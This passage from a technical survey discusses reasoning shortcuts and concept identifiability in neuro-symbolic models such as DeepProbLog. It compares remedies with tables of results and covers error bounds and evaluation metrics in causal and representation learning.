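Correct digits are not enough, because the training labels never cover an even digit followed by an odd one. Rule supervision alone does not help either, because the model learns the rule for correctly named digits, but the network may output different ones.

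This gap occurs only with learned rules. Addition gives the same result for 3 + 4 and 4 + 3, so a model with the fixed rule and a shared network has the same valid maps with or without the missing pairs. A learned rule has a separate entry for each order, and the two entries can differ.

Even with full supervision, the rule scored only 0.69 on the new pairs, and its score varied widely between runs. The label score was much more stable, so a good label score does not guarantee that the rule is right for every combination of true values.

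### Which remedies worked

Marconato and colleagues compared remedies on the even-odd version of MNIST-Addition. They labelled images of the digits 4 and 9, added a reconstruction penalty, or added an entropy term that rewards a model for using all digit values equally often. The table gives the average concept F1 score over ten runs, this time out of 100.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
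|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

In theory, the labels for 4 and 9 determine how the model reads every other digit, but adding these labels alone made no difference to DeepProbLog or Logic Tensor Networks. Logic Tensor Networks still scored 98 on the sums, so they must have misread even the labelled digits. One possible reason is that Marconato and colleagues chose the training settings by how well the models predicted the sums, which may have given the digit labels too little weight.

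The entropy term may have helped by keeping the models from settling early on wrong concepts. It has no comparable guarantee, because a shortcut can also use all ten values equally often. The Semantic Loss model benefited less from the term, perhaps because it predicts labels with an additional neural layer, which can adapt to wrong concepts.

Results on the driving data were more modest. The scores below are again out of 100 and come from the same 2023 study.

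| Model for BDD-OIA | Labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Extractor trained on concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the label score by three. An extractor trained only on concept labels reached a concept score of just 60, so shortcuts cannot explain all the unsupervised model's errors. Some annotations are also wrong. In many scenes where a left turn is possible, the concepts that would justify it are marked as absent.

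Fewer remedies work when the model learns its rule. On the parity task, Bortolotti and colleagues found that concept labels improved both the concepts and the rule, and that labelling more digits gave better results. Reconstruction and the entropy term did not further improve either, even when combined with contrastive learning, which only reduced collapse. Supervising the rule alone also did not help, as expected in a task that has shortcuts even when the rule is correct.

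### Causal methods on a physical system

Yao et al. and Kong et al. tested their methods for recovering causal variables on simulated data. In 2025, Gamella et al. built an optical experiment to test such methods on a real system. They controlled its inputs, so they knew the true factors behind each observation, and the system met the core assumptions of causal representation learning. They chose methods that represent different approaches in the field, and none recovered the factors.

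To find out why the methods failed, they replaced the physical process with a simpler simulated one. Most of the methods still failed, so complications in the real measurements cannot fully explain the failures. They call this a reproducibility problem. They also found that the real data violated common assumptions about the mixing function that some methods depended on heavily.

The optical experiment tests causal methods much as the sum of two digits tests neuro-symbolic ones, since both are simple cases in which recovery should be possible. The neuro-symbolic models mostly succeeded, but their task was easier because the two digits were already separated and every pair came with a label and, for DeepProbLog, a rule. The causal methods had no such rule to connect the factors to labels.

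### When the fit is almost perfect

A model can predict nearly all labels correctly and still have poor concepts, even when the task has no shortcuts. In the experiments on the sum, Bortolotti and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models with and without a small entropy term. Both versions scored 0.98 on the labels. The concept score was 0.99 with the term but 0.74 without it, and without it the score for the learned rule was only 0.37. The average negative log-likelihood also differed, at 0.11 with the term and 0.26 without it. The label score doesn't reflect this difference because it only counts whether the most probable label is correct.

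The bound by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, described earlier, limits such errors for a model with a fixed rule over k inputs, but only to a multiple of the k-th root of the label error. Suppose the rule is OR over k digits, and a network reads every digit as 1. The label is wrong only if all k digits are 0. If each digit is independently 0 with probability q, the network misreads a share q of the digits but gets only a share qᵏ of the labels wrong.

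| Number of digits | Wrong labels | Wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 1% | 22% |
| 5 | 1% | 40% |

In this example the concept error equals the k-th root of the label error, so no better bound of this general form is possible. Reducing the permitted concept error from 10 to 1 per cent requires roughly 100 times as many examples for two digits and 100,000 times as many for five.

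A particular task can be much more favourable than the general bound implies. In the sum task, a network that reads every 4 as a 9 gets the label wrong whenever the pair contains a 4, which is 19 per cent of pairs if all digits are equally common. The general bound uses only the 1 per cent in which both digits are 4. This is why the good models in the experiments had concept errors of about half their label errors, far below the square-root bound.

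Identifiability theorems in representation learning have a similar weakness. Roeder and his co-authors proved linear recovery only for two models with exactly the same output distribution. Nielsen and co-authors proved in 2025 that it can fail when the distributions are almost the same, because a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that is 0 only for identical distributions, does not guarantee similar representations.

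A classifier with four classes shows how this can happen. Suppose each class is an arrow of length 1 in a plane, and the model represents an image as an arrow of length 10 in the direction of its class. The score for each class is the dot product of the two arrows, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Two models arrange the classes differently:

| Direction | First model | Second model |
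|---|---|---|
| East | cat | cat |
| North | dog | car |
| West | car | dog |
| South | truck | truck |

For a picture of a cat, both models give "cat" a probability of 0.9999. They differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.0001, and the divergence between them is about 0.0005. But no linear map turns the first model's arrangement into the second's, because "cat" and "car" point in opposite directions in the first model and are at right angles in the second, and a linear map would keep them opposite.

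Nielsen and co-authors also observed dissimilar representations in models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then defined another distance between distributions and showed that a small value does imply similar representations. In their experiments with synthetic data, wider networks had distributions that were closer by this measure and representations that were more similar.

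### Comparing scores between the two fields

The same model can score well on the measure used in a neuro-symbolic study and poorly on the one used in an ICA study, or the reverse. If the concepts have fixed names, the natural measure is how often each concept is predicted correctly. In ICA, researchers usually match each learned factor to a true one and report the mean correlation coefficient, which is the average absolute correlation between the matched pairs. A third measure is how much information about the true factors the learned factors retain together.

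The table shows these measures for five concept maps for two binary concepts, assuming all four combinations are equally common. A constant concept counts as having a correlation of 0.

| Predicted concepts | Accuracy, fixed names | Mean correlation after matching | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ and g₂ | 100% | 1 | 2 bits |
| g₂ and g₁ (exchanged) | 50% | 1 | 2 bits |
| 1 − g₁ and 1 − g₂ (reversed) | 0% | 1 | 2 bits |
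| g₁ XOR g₂ and g₁ (mixed) | 50% | 0.5 | 2 bits |
| 0 and g₁ XOR g₂ (merged) | 50% | 0 | 1 bit |

Accuracy is 50 per cent for the exchanged, mixed and merged concepts, although they need very different repairs. Correlation distinguishes these three cases but gives reversed concepts the maximum score. The amount of information detects only the merging.

Like the ICA measure, the concept scores of Bortolotti and colleagues do not penalise a model for renaming concepts. Their collapse measure can miss much confusion, because it counts only values that the model never predicts. On the parity task, the self-explaining network had a collapse of 0.01 but identified only 53 per cent of the digits correctly.

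The score for a learned rule also depends on the learned concepts, because the true digits are translated into the model's own values before the rule's output is checked. If the network has merged several digits, the matching between digits and values is partly arbitrary, and a correct rule may be checked at the wrong entries. This may be why the model with full rule supervision but no digit labels scored only 0.56 for its rule on familiar pairs.
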